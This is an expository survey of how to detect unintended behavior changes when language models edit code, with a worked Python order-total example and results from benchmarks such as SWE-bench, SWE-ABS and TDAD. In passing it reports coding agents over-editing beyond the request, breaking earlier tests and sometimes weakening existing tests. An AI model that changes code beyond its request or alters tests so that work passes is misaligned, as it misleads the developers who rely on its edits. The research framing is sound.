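# Detecting unintended behavior changes outside the requested edit in generated code

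## What counts as an unintended change when code is edited

A code-editing model is a large language model that takes an existing program and an instruction in ordinary language and returns a changed version of the program. The instruction may be an issue (a bug report or feature request filed with the project) or just a sentence from a programmer. The change it asks for in what the program does is the *requested edit*. Any other change in the program's behavior that the request neither asks for nor requires is an *unintended behavior change*, and when it breaks something that worked before, programmers call it a *regression*. "Unintended" means not intended by the person who made the request, whatever led the model to make the change.

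The problem is older than language models. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes a pull request as having a title, a description, the developers' discussion, commit messages (short notes that the author attaches to each saved step) and a *diff*, the line-by-line list of what the change removes and adds. One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, was meant only to make the function `differential_entropy` support a common array interface. It also changed the function's result for a list of fourteen numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285, and the developers merged it without noticing. Such mistakes are common. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating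 systems were themselves incorrect.

Language models often change more code than the task needs. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), frontier models (the most capable ones available) edited 3.5 lines unnecessarily on average. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. For one bug that needed a single changed line, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and the masking of missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Extra edits don't always change behavior, but they often do. Among 530 heavily rewritten repairs that passed their tests, 34.7% changed the function's outputs, its side effects or the data it modifies. These repairs were the worst cases of over-editing, so the percentage doesn't apply to edits in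 general.

### One small program and four edits

Take a module that adds up the prices in an order:

```python
def parse_price(s):
    return float(s)

def order_total(items, tax=0.2):
    total = 0.0
    for s in items:
        total += parse_price(s)
    return total * (1 + tax)
```

Python's `float` turns the string `"12.50"` into the number 12.5. It raises an error on `"1,299.00"`, because of the comma, and on an empty string. The request is to make `parse_price` accept thousands separators.

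Edit A deletes the commas before converting:

```python
    return float(s.replace(",", ""))
```

Edit B does the same and adds a fallback:

```python
    return float(s.replace(",", "") or 0)
```

Python treats an empty string as false, so `"" or 0` evaluates to 0, and an empty price now gives 0.0 instead of an error.

Edit C returns the same result as edit A for every string but replaces nearly all the code. It strips the commas one character at a time in a loop, renames the local variables and spreads the tax calculation over several lines. Rewrites like this are easy to get slightly wrong. If edit C had also replaced the loop in `order_total` with Python's built-in `sum`, some totals would have changed in their last decimal places, because since version 3.12 `sum` corrects for rounding error when adding floats and a plain loop does not.

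Edit D is edit A plus a renaming: the parameter `tax` of `order_total` becomes `tax_rate`. Any code elsewhere that calls `order_total(items, tax=0.1)` now fails.

### The preservation condition

Unintended changes occur either in a function that the request never mentioned, as in Edit D, or in the edited function itself, for an input the request did not concern, as in Edit B.

A function's behavior can change when a function it calls changes, even if its own text stays the same, as *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) points out. Edit B leaves the text of `order_total` unchanged, but `order_total(["10.00", ""])`, which used to stop with an error, now returns 12.0. An order with a missing price goes through, and the customer gets the item free.

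The old and new versions should give the same result for every allowed input outside the requested change. If X is the set of allowed inputs and R is the part of X that the request concerns, then new(x) = old(x) should hold for every x in X but not in R.

This preservation condition is only half of what makes an edit good, since it places no demand on R. An edit that changes nothing meets it. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behavior. An untouched program may preserve everything and still fail the task.

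The choice of X can determine whether an edit counts as a regression. `float` accepts numbers as well as strings, so the old `parse_price(5)` returned 5.0. Edit A crashes on the same call because Python integers have no `replace` method. If callers may pass numbers, even edit A contains a regression. This example therefore assumes that `parse_price` takes only strings. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) includes such choices in its definition of equivalence, which specifies the allowed inputs, the behavior a caller can observe, the assumptions about outside dependencies and stored state, and a rule for runs that time out. These choices must be made before the comparison, because otherwise anyone could dismiss an inconvenient difference between the two versions by declaring the input invalid.

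*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) gives a usable definition of "the same result", based on running a test on both versions of the code. There is a *behavioral difference* if exactly one run ends in an error, if both end in errors of different types, or if neither ends in an error and the outputs differ. Hu, Cadar and Pradel remove incidental details such as timestamps before comparing, and discard tests whose results vary from run to run. By this definition, edit B differs from the old code on the empty string. On a lone comma, the old code and edit A raise the same type of error, and the change in the message's wording does not count as a difference.

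Whether an edit changes behavior also depends on who uses the result. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that should trim a box's width and height but trims only the width. After a fix corrects the height, a caller that reads only the width still gets the same number, but a comparison of the whole box would flag the corrected height as a change.

Counting errors as results is a choice, and it determines whether edit B counts as an unintended change. Charalambous and colleagues object that full equivalence "rejects the very edit being made", and they use a weaker relation, conditional equivalence. It requires the two versions to agree only on inputs where the old version has a chosen property, which marks the behavior worth preserving. The new version may differ on all other inputs, which leaves room for a bug fix. If the property is "runs without an error", the old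 `parse_price` lacks it on `"1,299.00"`, so the edit is free to change that case, as it should be. But the old version also lacks it on the empty string, so conditional equivalence allows edit B too. Catching edit B requires treating the old error on an empty price as behavior worth keeping.

R is the hardest part to define. It clearly includes `"1,299.00"` and excludes `"12.50"`, but `"12,50"`, which is how a German shop writes twelve euros fifty, is harder to classify. The old version stopped with an error on that string, while all four edits return 1250.0, which is 100 times the intended price. The comma is a decimal separator there, so a strict reader would find an unintended change in edit A. A looser reader would reply that the shop writes its prices the English way, so the case never comes up. Comparing the two programs cannot settle this; a person or a model has to interpret the request.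 In what follows, R contains every string with a comma and every order that includes such a string.

### What the checks report

There are four ways to look for unintended behavior changes. The first is to run the project's own tests. The second is *differential testing*, which runs the old and new code on the same inputs and compares the results. The third is to try to prove *semantic equivalence*, meaning that the two versions behave identically on every allowed input. The fourth is to compare the *API surface*, the names, parameters and types through which other code uses a module. *Diff size*, the rival measure, ignores behavior and counts the lines or tokens (units of code such as names or brackets) that an edit changes.

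Suppose the project has three tests. They check that `"12.50"` gives 12.5, that `"1,299.00"` gives 1299.0, and that an order of `"10.00"` and `"5.00"` comes to 18.0.

| | Edit B (empty price gives 0.0) | Edit C (full rewrite) | Edit D (`tax` renamed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's tests | All three pass. | All three pass. | All three pass. |
| Differential testing | A difference outside R appears only if someone tries an empty string. | The only differences are on strings with commas. | A difference outside R appears only if a call writes `tax=`. |
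| Semantic equivalence, leaving out R | The proof fails, and the empty string is the counterexample. | The proof succeeds. | The proof succeeds if the checker matches parameters by position. |
| API surface | Nothing has changed. | Nothing has changed. | The parameter `tax` is gone, which can break callers. |
| Diff size | Nine tokens, two more than edit A. | Nearly every line. | Nine tokens, two more than edit A. |

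Diff size makes edit C look far worse than edits B and D, which look the same, but C is the only one of the three that doesn't change behavior outside the request.

### Misses, false alarms and the oracle problem

A *miss* is an unintended change that a check lets through, and a *false alarm* is an acceptable edit that a check flags. In the table, the tests miss edits B and D, and the API surface comparison misses edit B. Diff size flags edit C, which is a false alarm if only behavior matters, though a reviewer who has to read the rewritten module may not consider the edit acceptable.

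Tests can miss a behavior change because they run the program on only some inputs. Liang and colleagues note that a single discrepancy is enough to show that two versions are not equivalent. Finding no discrepancy in a finite set of tests is much weaker evidence that they are equivalent. For example, a hundred more tests with ordinary prices would not expose edit B.

False alarms have a different cause. An edit that does its job makes the old and new versions differ somewhere, as edit A does on `"1,299.00"`, so a check that reports every difference will flag good edits all day long. Hu and colleagues generated tests for 439 pull requests from four Python projects and found behavioral differences in 350 of them. They then looked more closely at 70 in which only their tool had exposed a difference. An automatic classifier marked seven of these as regressions, and on inspection five were real.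 (They classified at most five tests per pull request, so a few more may have escaped.)

Tests can also raise false alarms. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, note that renaming a method breaks any test that relies on the old name. Similarly, if a user asked to rename the parameter `tax` to `tax_rate`, an old test that passes `tax=` would fail even though the edit was correct.

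Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, generated tests that passed on the old code and failed on the proposed code, and asked engineers about 41 such failures to learn whether the change was intended. Eight were real faults, four of them serious. They call any such failure a weak catch, and a strong catch only if the test is right to fail. Harman and colleagues had guessed that engineers would tolerate about one false alarm for every four real catches. In this study there were roughly four false alarms for every real catch, which was tolerable because dismissing an intended change took only a few minutes.

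Before calling a difference a fault, a tester needs an *oracle*, which is any means of deciding whether an observed result is right. Good oracles are scarce, and testers call this the *oracle problem*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that recognizes leap years. If the function returns false for 1900, a tester has to know that 1900 was not a leap year to approve the answer. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

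The previous version of the program is an easy substitute. Harman and colleagues call it the regression oracle, meaning that the new version should do whatever the old one did. The preservation condition applies this oracle to every input outside R. The oracle is useless inside R because the user wants to change the old behavior there.

Even outside R, the regression oracle requires the new code to keep old bugs. Pradel's tool Testora, which compares the differences it finds with the stated purpose of a pull request, found 30 pull requests with unintended changes. Nineteen contained regressions, and the other eleven fixed a bug by accident. All 30 violate the preservation condition, but few projects would want to undo the eleven accidental fixes.

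People also disagree about what is right, and Harman and colleagues warn that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. A shop that gives away samples might welcome Edit B, which counts an empty price as zero, but the change would still be unrequested. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* states that equivalence cannot determine whether such an extension is desirable, and leaves that decision to the issue text, tests or a human reviewer.

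### How a check can train a model

An automatic check can both warn a reviewer and help train the model that writes the edits. Zhu and colleagues trained models in three different ways, all using edit size among repairs that pass the tests as the signal.

The simplest method filters training examples. It generates eight candidate repairs for each buggy program, drops those that fail the tests, and trains the model to imitate the three that change the least code. A second method pairs the smallest passing edit with the largest from the same candidates, and uses direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the smaller one. The third method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several complete attempts at each task, called *rollouts* (16 per task here). Each attempt receives a *reward*, a number that training tries to raise.

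Failing to detect an unintended change causes harm by any of these routes. For instance, a filter that runs only the three tests from the example keeps edit B, and the model then learns to imitate that edit.

Reinforcement learning for code often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a group of attempts at one task, and a checker gives each one a reward. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

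Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the thousands-separator task, six producing edit A and two producing edit B. If the reward is 1 for passing the three tests and 0 otherwise, all eight attempts score 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these attempts. If a fourth test expects an error on the empty string, the six attempts with edit A score 1 and the two with edit B score 0. The average is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each edit A gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each edit B about −1.73, so training makes edit B less likely.

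Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, if k of a group's G attempts succeed, the strength of the update equals the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous, which they call silent. For groups of eight, they put the share of silent groups at 44% across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. *DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups and samples more tasks until the batch contains only mixed ones. Attempts rarely tie on a graded score such as edit size, so it can separate attempts that all pass the tests, whether or not they differ in behavior.

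A check that raises a false alarm on every attempt is as useless for this kind of training as one that never raises any. False alarms can also make training counterproductive. Suppose the reward is 1 if the new version is equivalent to the old one on every input, even where the request calls for a change, and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight attempts carry out the request and score 0, and one returns the code untouched and scores 1, the untouched version gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. Training would then push the model toward leaving the code unchanged.

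## The case for the project's own tests

Programmers already run the first of the four checks, the project's own tests, every day. A test is a short program that calls the code and compares the result with a value that somebody wrote down. In the order example, a person worked out that 10.00 plus 5.00 with 20% tax comes to 18.0 and put that number in a test. That number is the test's oracle, but only for that one order.

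People who rely on tests argue that a project's test suite is the best record of the behavior people care about. Developers who fix a bug or add a feature usually include a test for it in the same pull request, and the test stays in the project. When an old test fails, the edit has changed a result that someone thought worth checking. Comparing two versions on arbitrary inputs doesn't single out the behavior that matters, and few of the differences that Hu and colleagues examined were regressions.

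Tests are also cheap to repeat. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built a benchmark from the histories of 140 Python projects and estimated that one round of tests cost about a tenth of a cent in computing. The median round took 16 or 17 seconds. The estimate excludes the work of writing the tests, but in an established project much of that work is already done.

Another model can review the edit without any tests, but this works badly. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge correct and incorrect implementations of the same requests, and the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the incorrect implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

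Many projects run their test suite automatically on every proposed change (continuous integration), so tests already stop some bad edits. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 pull requests from coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code on their own, by the reason they were rejected. Reviewers had abandoned 228 of them. Of the 133 that failed because of their code, 99 had broken the build or failed a test.

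### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, turned this everyday practice into a way to grade agents. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task uses a resolved GitHub issue from one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and returns a *patch*, a diff that the benchmark can apply to the code. The developers' own fix is the *reference patch*, which the agent doesn't see.

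The benchmark then runs two lists of tests. A *fail-to-pass test* fails before the reference patch and passes after it, so it checks the requested edit. A *pass-to-pass test* passes both before and after, so it checks that old behavior remains. A patch counts as resolving the issue only if it passes every test on both lists.

The pass-to-pass list leaves out any old test that the reference patch breaks. Suppose the order module had a test that expects an error on `"1,299.00"`. Edit A would break that test, and so would any other correct edit, including the reference patch, because the user asked for the change. The test would therefore be left off the list. For the tested inputs, the reference patch determines which changes belong to the request. A developer who uses an agent at work has no reference patch and has to decide, for each failing old test, whether the edit is wrong or the test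 is out of date.

Giving each patch a single verdict hides regressions. An agent that fixes the issue but breaks something else gets the same zero as one that returns nothing. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) point out in *TDAD* that the benchmark collects pass-to-pass results, but the public rankings don't show them. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark for changes that span several repositories, reports pass-to-pass and fail-to-pass results separately. All seven agent configurations kept a larger share of old tests passing when they fixed bugs than when they added features. On the feature tasks, the Gemini configuration passed 95.1% of the pass-to-pass tests and 2.6% of the fail-to-pass tests, which is close to what an agent would score by changing nothing.

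The lists themselves contain errors. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) traced many of them to the program that reads test names from SWE-bench's logs. In one Django task, that program recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that 93 professional developers had screened for OpenAI. After repairing the program, Yu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

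OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. WideSWE and the benchmark by Cuadron and Gupta still use its scoring method, with the same two kinds of test.

### Choosing which tests to run

A large project may have so many tests that running all of them after every edit takes too long. *Regression test selection* runs only the tests that the edit could affect. One way to do this is to record which lines each test executes and, when an edit changes a line, run the tests that executed it. After an edit to `parse_price`, this method would also run the test of `order_total`, which calls `parse_price`, but would skip a test of the shop's address labels.

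*PerfAgent* (2026), a system that makes existing code run faster, uses pytest-testmon in this way after each round of edits. It ran 66–99% fewer tests than the full suite on one benchmark and 47–98% fewer on another. Other selectors use only the source text, tracing which functions call each other or which files import each other. Chianti, a Java tool that Alonso and colleagues mention, compares the call structure of the old and new versions.

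Selection saves time but adds no coverage. If no test in the suite tries an empty price, no selector will find one.

### TDAD, step by step

Projects traditionally select tests after a developer has committed a change. Alonso and colleagues' tool, TDAD, selects them earlier so that an agent can check its work before submitting it.

TDAD first reads every Python file in the project and builds a graph whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. The edges record which file contains a function, which function calls another, which file imports another, which class inherits from another, and which test exercises which piece of code. The test edges are the hardest to get right, because projects organize their tests differently. TDAD matches tests to code mainly by name. It links `test_foo.py` to `foo.py`, tries shorter and shorter versions of the name if that fails, and picks the file in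 the nearest directory if several match.

Given the files that an edit changes, TDAD then scores each test for how likely the edit is to affect it:

score = 0.7 × (weight of the link) + 0.3 × (confidence in the link)

| How the test relates to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests the code directly. | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| It depends on the changed file. | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
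| It reaches the code through one to three calls. | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| It imports the changed file. | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

A test with several links keeps its highest score. TDAD treats scores of 0.8 and above as high risk and scores below 0.5 as low risk, and by default it selects at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues set the constants by judgment, then let an automated loop adjust them, so the exact values don't mean much. The analysis also can't follow calls that a Python program decides on only at runtime.

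The agent sees almost none of this beyond the test map, a text file in which each line pairs a source file with a test file. It also gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the map for related tests, run them, and repair whatever fails.

Alonso and colleagues tried this on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, with its weights quantized to 4 bits (stored at low precision) so that it would run on consumer hardware. They compared the test map with a default prompt, and with a prompt that told the agent to write tests before code but didn't name the existing tests to run.

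| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass failures | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

The test map cut failures by 72%, while the test-first instructions increased them. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded the project's code out of the model's limited context, and that the model attempted bigger fixes that touched more files. They add that larger models may not be affected this way.

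Most of the drop from 562 failures to 155 comes from two tasks in Astropy, an astronomy library. They account for 402 of the 562 failures, because in each of them the patch made every old test fail. With the test map, the agent broke only 12 of 322 tests in one of these tasks and produced no patch for the other. Without those two tasks, the failure rate is 1.8% for the default prompt and 1.7% for the test map. Failures rose to 799 under test-first instructions, but four tasks in which every old test failed account for 683 of them.

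The map didn't reduce the share of patches that broke at least one test, which was 30% with the default prompt and about a third with the map. The agent with the map also returned an empty patch for 26 tasks, up from 14 without it, and an empty patch can't break anything. Alonso and colleagues regard the empty patches as sensible caution. In a second trial, with 25 tasks and a different small model, no patch broke a test with or without the map, so the trial couldn't show a reduction. At most, the experiment suggests that running the related tests before submitting helps a weak agent avoid the occasional patch that breaks everything.

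### Regressions over many edits

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) studies what agents break over months of development. Its benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task has a starting version and a target version of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes) apart. Two agents, an architect and a programmer, take turns for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the architect checks which of the target version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements, and the programmer changes the code to meet them.

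Chen and colleagues measure progress by *normalized change*. If n(c) is the number of tests that version c of the code passes, c₀ is the starting version and c\* is the target, then the normalized change a(c) is:

- (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)) if c passes at least as many tests as c₀
- (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if it passes fewer

If the starting version passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, a version that passes 130 scores 0.6 and one that passes 80 scores −0.2. A score of 1 means the agents have matched the target, and −1 means they have broken every test that used to pass. A task's overall score averages these values over all rounds and can give later rounds more weight, so that early shortcuts lower the score if they make later work harder.

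Normalized change is a net figure, so an agent that makes ten new tests pass and breaks ten old ones appears to have made no progress. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any round. The rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20.

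These rates are probably worse than they would be in practice because the benchmark doesn't let the agent run any tests. The programmer's prompt forbids it, while also asking for necessary changes only. The rates measure how often models break tested behavior when they can't run the test suite, which is a good argument for letting them run it.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) similarly found that scores above 80% on separate tasks fell to 38% at best when each task built on the one before. The agents kept adding features but failed to prevent regressions.

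Newer models break existing tests less often. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave agents 199 tasks on Scorch, a framework that extends the numerical library PyTorch. Claude Opus 4.6 broke existing tests in 27% of its attempts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, in 16%.

Cuadron and Gupta have the most recent results, from November 2026. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request started from the code the previous one had left. After each request, they ran hidden tests and didn't tell the agent the outcome. Although the agents could run their own tests, a previously passing test broke at least once in 22.9% of the chains for Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, and in 42.8% for Kimi K3, the worst. Regressions were also the most common reason for a chain's first failure, making up 37–55% of first failures depending on the model.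 These percentages are rough because another model labeled the failures.

Cuadron and Gupta counted 1,251 regressions in which a previously passing test failed. In 1,111 of them, the agent broke tests that were hidden from it and belonged to an earlier request in the same chain. In 126, it broke only the project's original tests. So the agents mostly broke behavior they had added themselves.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 was asked to make some decorators (functions that wrap other functions) stackable. It searched the project's history for earlier expectations to respect and found that the decorators had first appeared in the latest commit. It concluded that nobody depended on them yet and redesigned them, which caused two hidden tests from the earlier request to fail. If those tests had been in the project, the agent could have run them.

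Agents also repair more failing tests when they are told about the failure. Without being told, the ten models repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests during the next request. After a single message that verification had failed, they repaired 28–60%. In a further trial with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the message without names. However, the extra repair round also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

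### What thin suites let through

These counts include a regression only if a test covers the behavior that changed. In the order example, edits B and D passed all three tests. Two projects have tried to measure how much the tests in SWE-bench miss.

UTBoost uses a model to write additional tests for each task. The model picks the file where a new test belongs, then the function, then the lines. UTBoost runs the new tests on the code with the reference patch and with the agent's patch, and if the results differ, two people examine the case. One task asked for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test left out values in both lists of coordinates at once, so it passed a patch that crashed when only one list had gaps. UTBoost found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests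 for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found far more by attacking the tests deliberately. Their method has two stages.

In the first, a model writes tests for the issue and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. SWE-ABS then uses program slicing to find the lines in the surrounding function or class that affect the edited lines or depend on them. The model writes more tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

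In the second stage, a model writes deliberately wrong patches. Each is a variation on the reference patch that has a subtle fault but still passes the original tests. Three models vote on whether the variation concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. For every wrong patch that passes the current tests, SWE-ABS adds a test that rejects it. If a correct variation fails a test, the test is too strict, and SWE-ABS loosens it. In the order example, edit B could be one such faulty variation on edit A, and the new test would then expect an error on an empty price.

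Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected 105. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One Django task involved putting a database password into an environment variable, which has to be a string. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other types to strings.

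Most of the gain over asking a model for more tests came from the second stage. The first batch of new tests exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and the second stage, which used deliberately wrong patches, raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it doesn't check the result that the fault changes.

Stronger tests can also reject good patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues found new tests that required details of the reference patch, and they corrected those tests before counting rejections. Without those tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, so excessive strictness doesn't explain the result.

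### Failed fixes and damage elsewhere

Nearly one in five of these passing patches was wrong, but the wrong patches did not necessarily contain regressions. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47% as wrong logic and 35% as incomplete fixes. In their later breakdown, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, the figures were 46% and 29%, and the rest were mistakes about data types and boundary cases. Neither breakdown has a category for damage to unrelated behavior, partly because SWE-ABS's tests target the issue and its slicing stops at the function or class that the patch edits. The 2,184 rejections are strong evidence that the tests of requested behavior are not thorough, but they are little evidence of how many regressions the pass-to-pass tests miss.

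METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually merged.

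Maintainers who rejected a patch chose a main reason from a set of options, one of which was that the patch touched and broke unrelated code. METR charts how often they chose each reason but doesn't state a percentage for this one. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), reads the chart as showing that they rarely chose it. Poor code quality was a frequent complaint, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many other rejections were for patches that hadn't fixed the problem.

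This is weak evidence that damage elsewhere is rare. The maintainers had no continuous integration and had to spot any damage by reading the diff, and SciPy's developers missed the change to `differential_entropy` when they reviewed code that way. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later benchmark, from the company Cognition, that combines held-out tests with a checklist maintainers write for each task. The checklist covers regressions.

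Figures from ordinary code review also combine the two problems. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) groups new bugs and broken compatibility into a single category, which accounts for 10.5% of rejections.

Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests separate the kinds of failure more cleanly. Of 4,787 failed requests, 3,384 failed only tests of the new behavior, 1,153 passed all of those tests but broke an older one, and 250 failed both kinds. The 1,153 are the best argument for pass-to-pass tests, because anyone who tested only the requested change would think those edits were finished.

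In the TDAD experiment, by contrast, no patch that passed its fail-to-pass tests broke a pass-to-pass test, so the pass-to-pass tests did not rule out any additional patches. The difference may come from the models, because a weak model tends to break things in patches that also fail at the task, whereas a strong one can complete the task and still break something else.

Pass-to-pass tests can't verify the requested edit. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) used tests to decide which pieces of an agent's patch were unnecessary. When the procedure used only the pre-existing tests, it removed 2,540 necessary pieces across 6,724 patches, because those tests pass even without the fix.

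### Strengthening the suite

Someone who favors tests can accept all of this and reply that a thin suite is a reason to write more tests. SWE-ABS suggests that this is affordable, since it spent about $5 for each task whose tests it improved, compared with $80 for UTBoost. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, but its tests also leave plenty to improve. SWE-ABS exposed wrong patches in 97 of the 150 tasks sampled from it.

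SWE-ABS needs a reference patch to determine the correct behavior, and a developer with a new request doesn't have one. But the old code already has the behavior that an edit should preserve, so the developer can write tests for that behavior before a correct fix exists.

Scorch is an example of a project with a stronger regression suite. Most of its tests generate random numerical arrays in many shapes and storage formats, then compare Scorch's result with PyTorch's or with the result of a slower, trusted path through the same code. One such test covers far more inputs than a hand-written example. Yan and Kjolstad could use the suite for grading in the form the developers maintain. However, few programs have a trusted second implementation to compare with. The developers of an online shop, for example, would have to write one to check its order totals.

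Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest a simpler remedy of adding tests for each new feature as soon as it exists, because their agents broke new features most often. These tests are more useful if someone other than the agent that wrote the code writes them. In the same study, the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, and an agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into its code and its test. Agents may also weaken existing tests, which Yan and Kjolstad had to check for.

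Two more tests would be enough for the order module. One would check that an empty price string raises an error, which would catch edit B. The other would call `order_total` with `tax=0.1`, which would catch edit D. Each test takes a line or two, but someone has to think of testing the empty string.

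## The case for running the old and new code on the same inputs

Differential testing doesn't need anyone to write down expected results, because it takes them from the old version of the program. The tester only supplies inputs, and a computer can generate those by the thousand. For the order module, a few lines are enough:

```python
def outcome(f, s):
    try:
        return f(s)
    except Exception as e:
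        return type(e)

for s in ["12.50", "7", "abc", ""]:
    if outcome(old.parse_price, s) != outcome(new.parse_price, s):
        print("different result for", repr(s))
```

With edit B as the new version, this prints one line, for the empty string, without anyone having to decide in advance what an empty price should do.

People who favor this approach regard the old code as the best specification of what should stay the same. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) calls this kind of requirement a relative specification because it describes the new program in terms of the previous one. Tests and documentation describe a small part of what a program does, while the old code gives a result for every input, including cases that nobody wrote down but other code relies on.

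The case for running the old and new code on the same inputs is strongest for refactoring, because the request asks for no change in behavior and every difference is therefore unintended. After a bug fix or a new feature, somebody still has to separate the requested differences from the unintended ones.

The old code may also be wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that tests which assert a program's current behavior assume that the program is correct, and cites a finding that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults instead of 25%. This is a serious problem when looking for bugs in the old code, but much less serious when only checking whether an edit changed anything.

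### From compilers to pull requests

In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) developed the method for C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A tester would have to follow every step the computer takes to find the right output of a randomly generated program by hand. McKeeman instead gave the same program to several compilers and examined the cases in which one produced a different result from the others, crashed or never finished.

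McKeeman put most of the work into the inputs. A compiler's outermost layer rejects a string of random characters, so the string tests nothing deeper. To reach the deeper layers, McKeeman built generators at seven levels, from random characters up to programs modeled on real ones. Inputs from the lower levels also exposed bugs. One compiler couldn't handle a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and another rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`.

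Two correct compilers can also disagree, because the C standard leaves the result of some operations open. When a difference appeared, McKeeman generated the program again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if the program had broken the standard. Developers did not always welcome reports of the remaining differences, and a typical reply was "Nobody would do that."

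An edit provides two programs to compare without extra work. Evans and Savoia (2007), in *Differential Testing*, generated one set of tests from the original system and another from the modified system, and ran both sets on both versions. In three programs, they found 21%, 34% and 21% more behavior changes than with regression testing alone. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe the same practice at Google, where hand-written test cases could no longer keep up with the code.

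Functions deep inside a project are hard to run. *ChangeGuard* (Gröninger, Souza and Pradel, 2024) gives an example from Scrapy, a library for crawling websites. Its developers shortened the code that sets a retry limit by using Python's `or`, as edit B does. The new code treated a limit of 0 as false and replaced it with the default. The developers noticed several days later.

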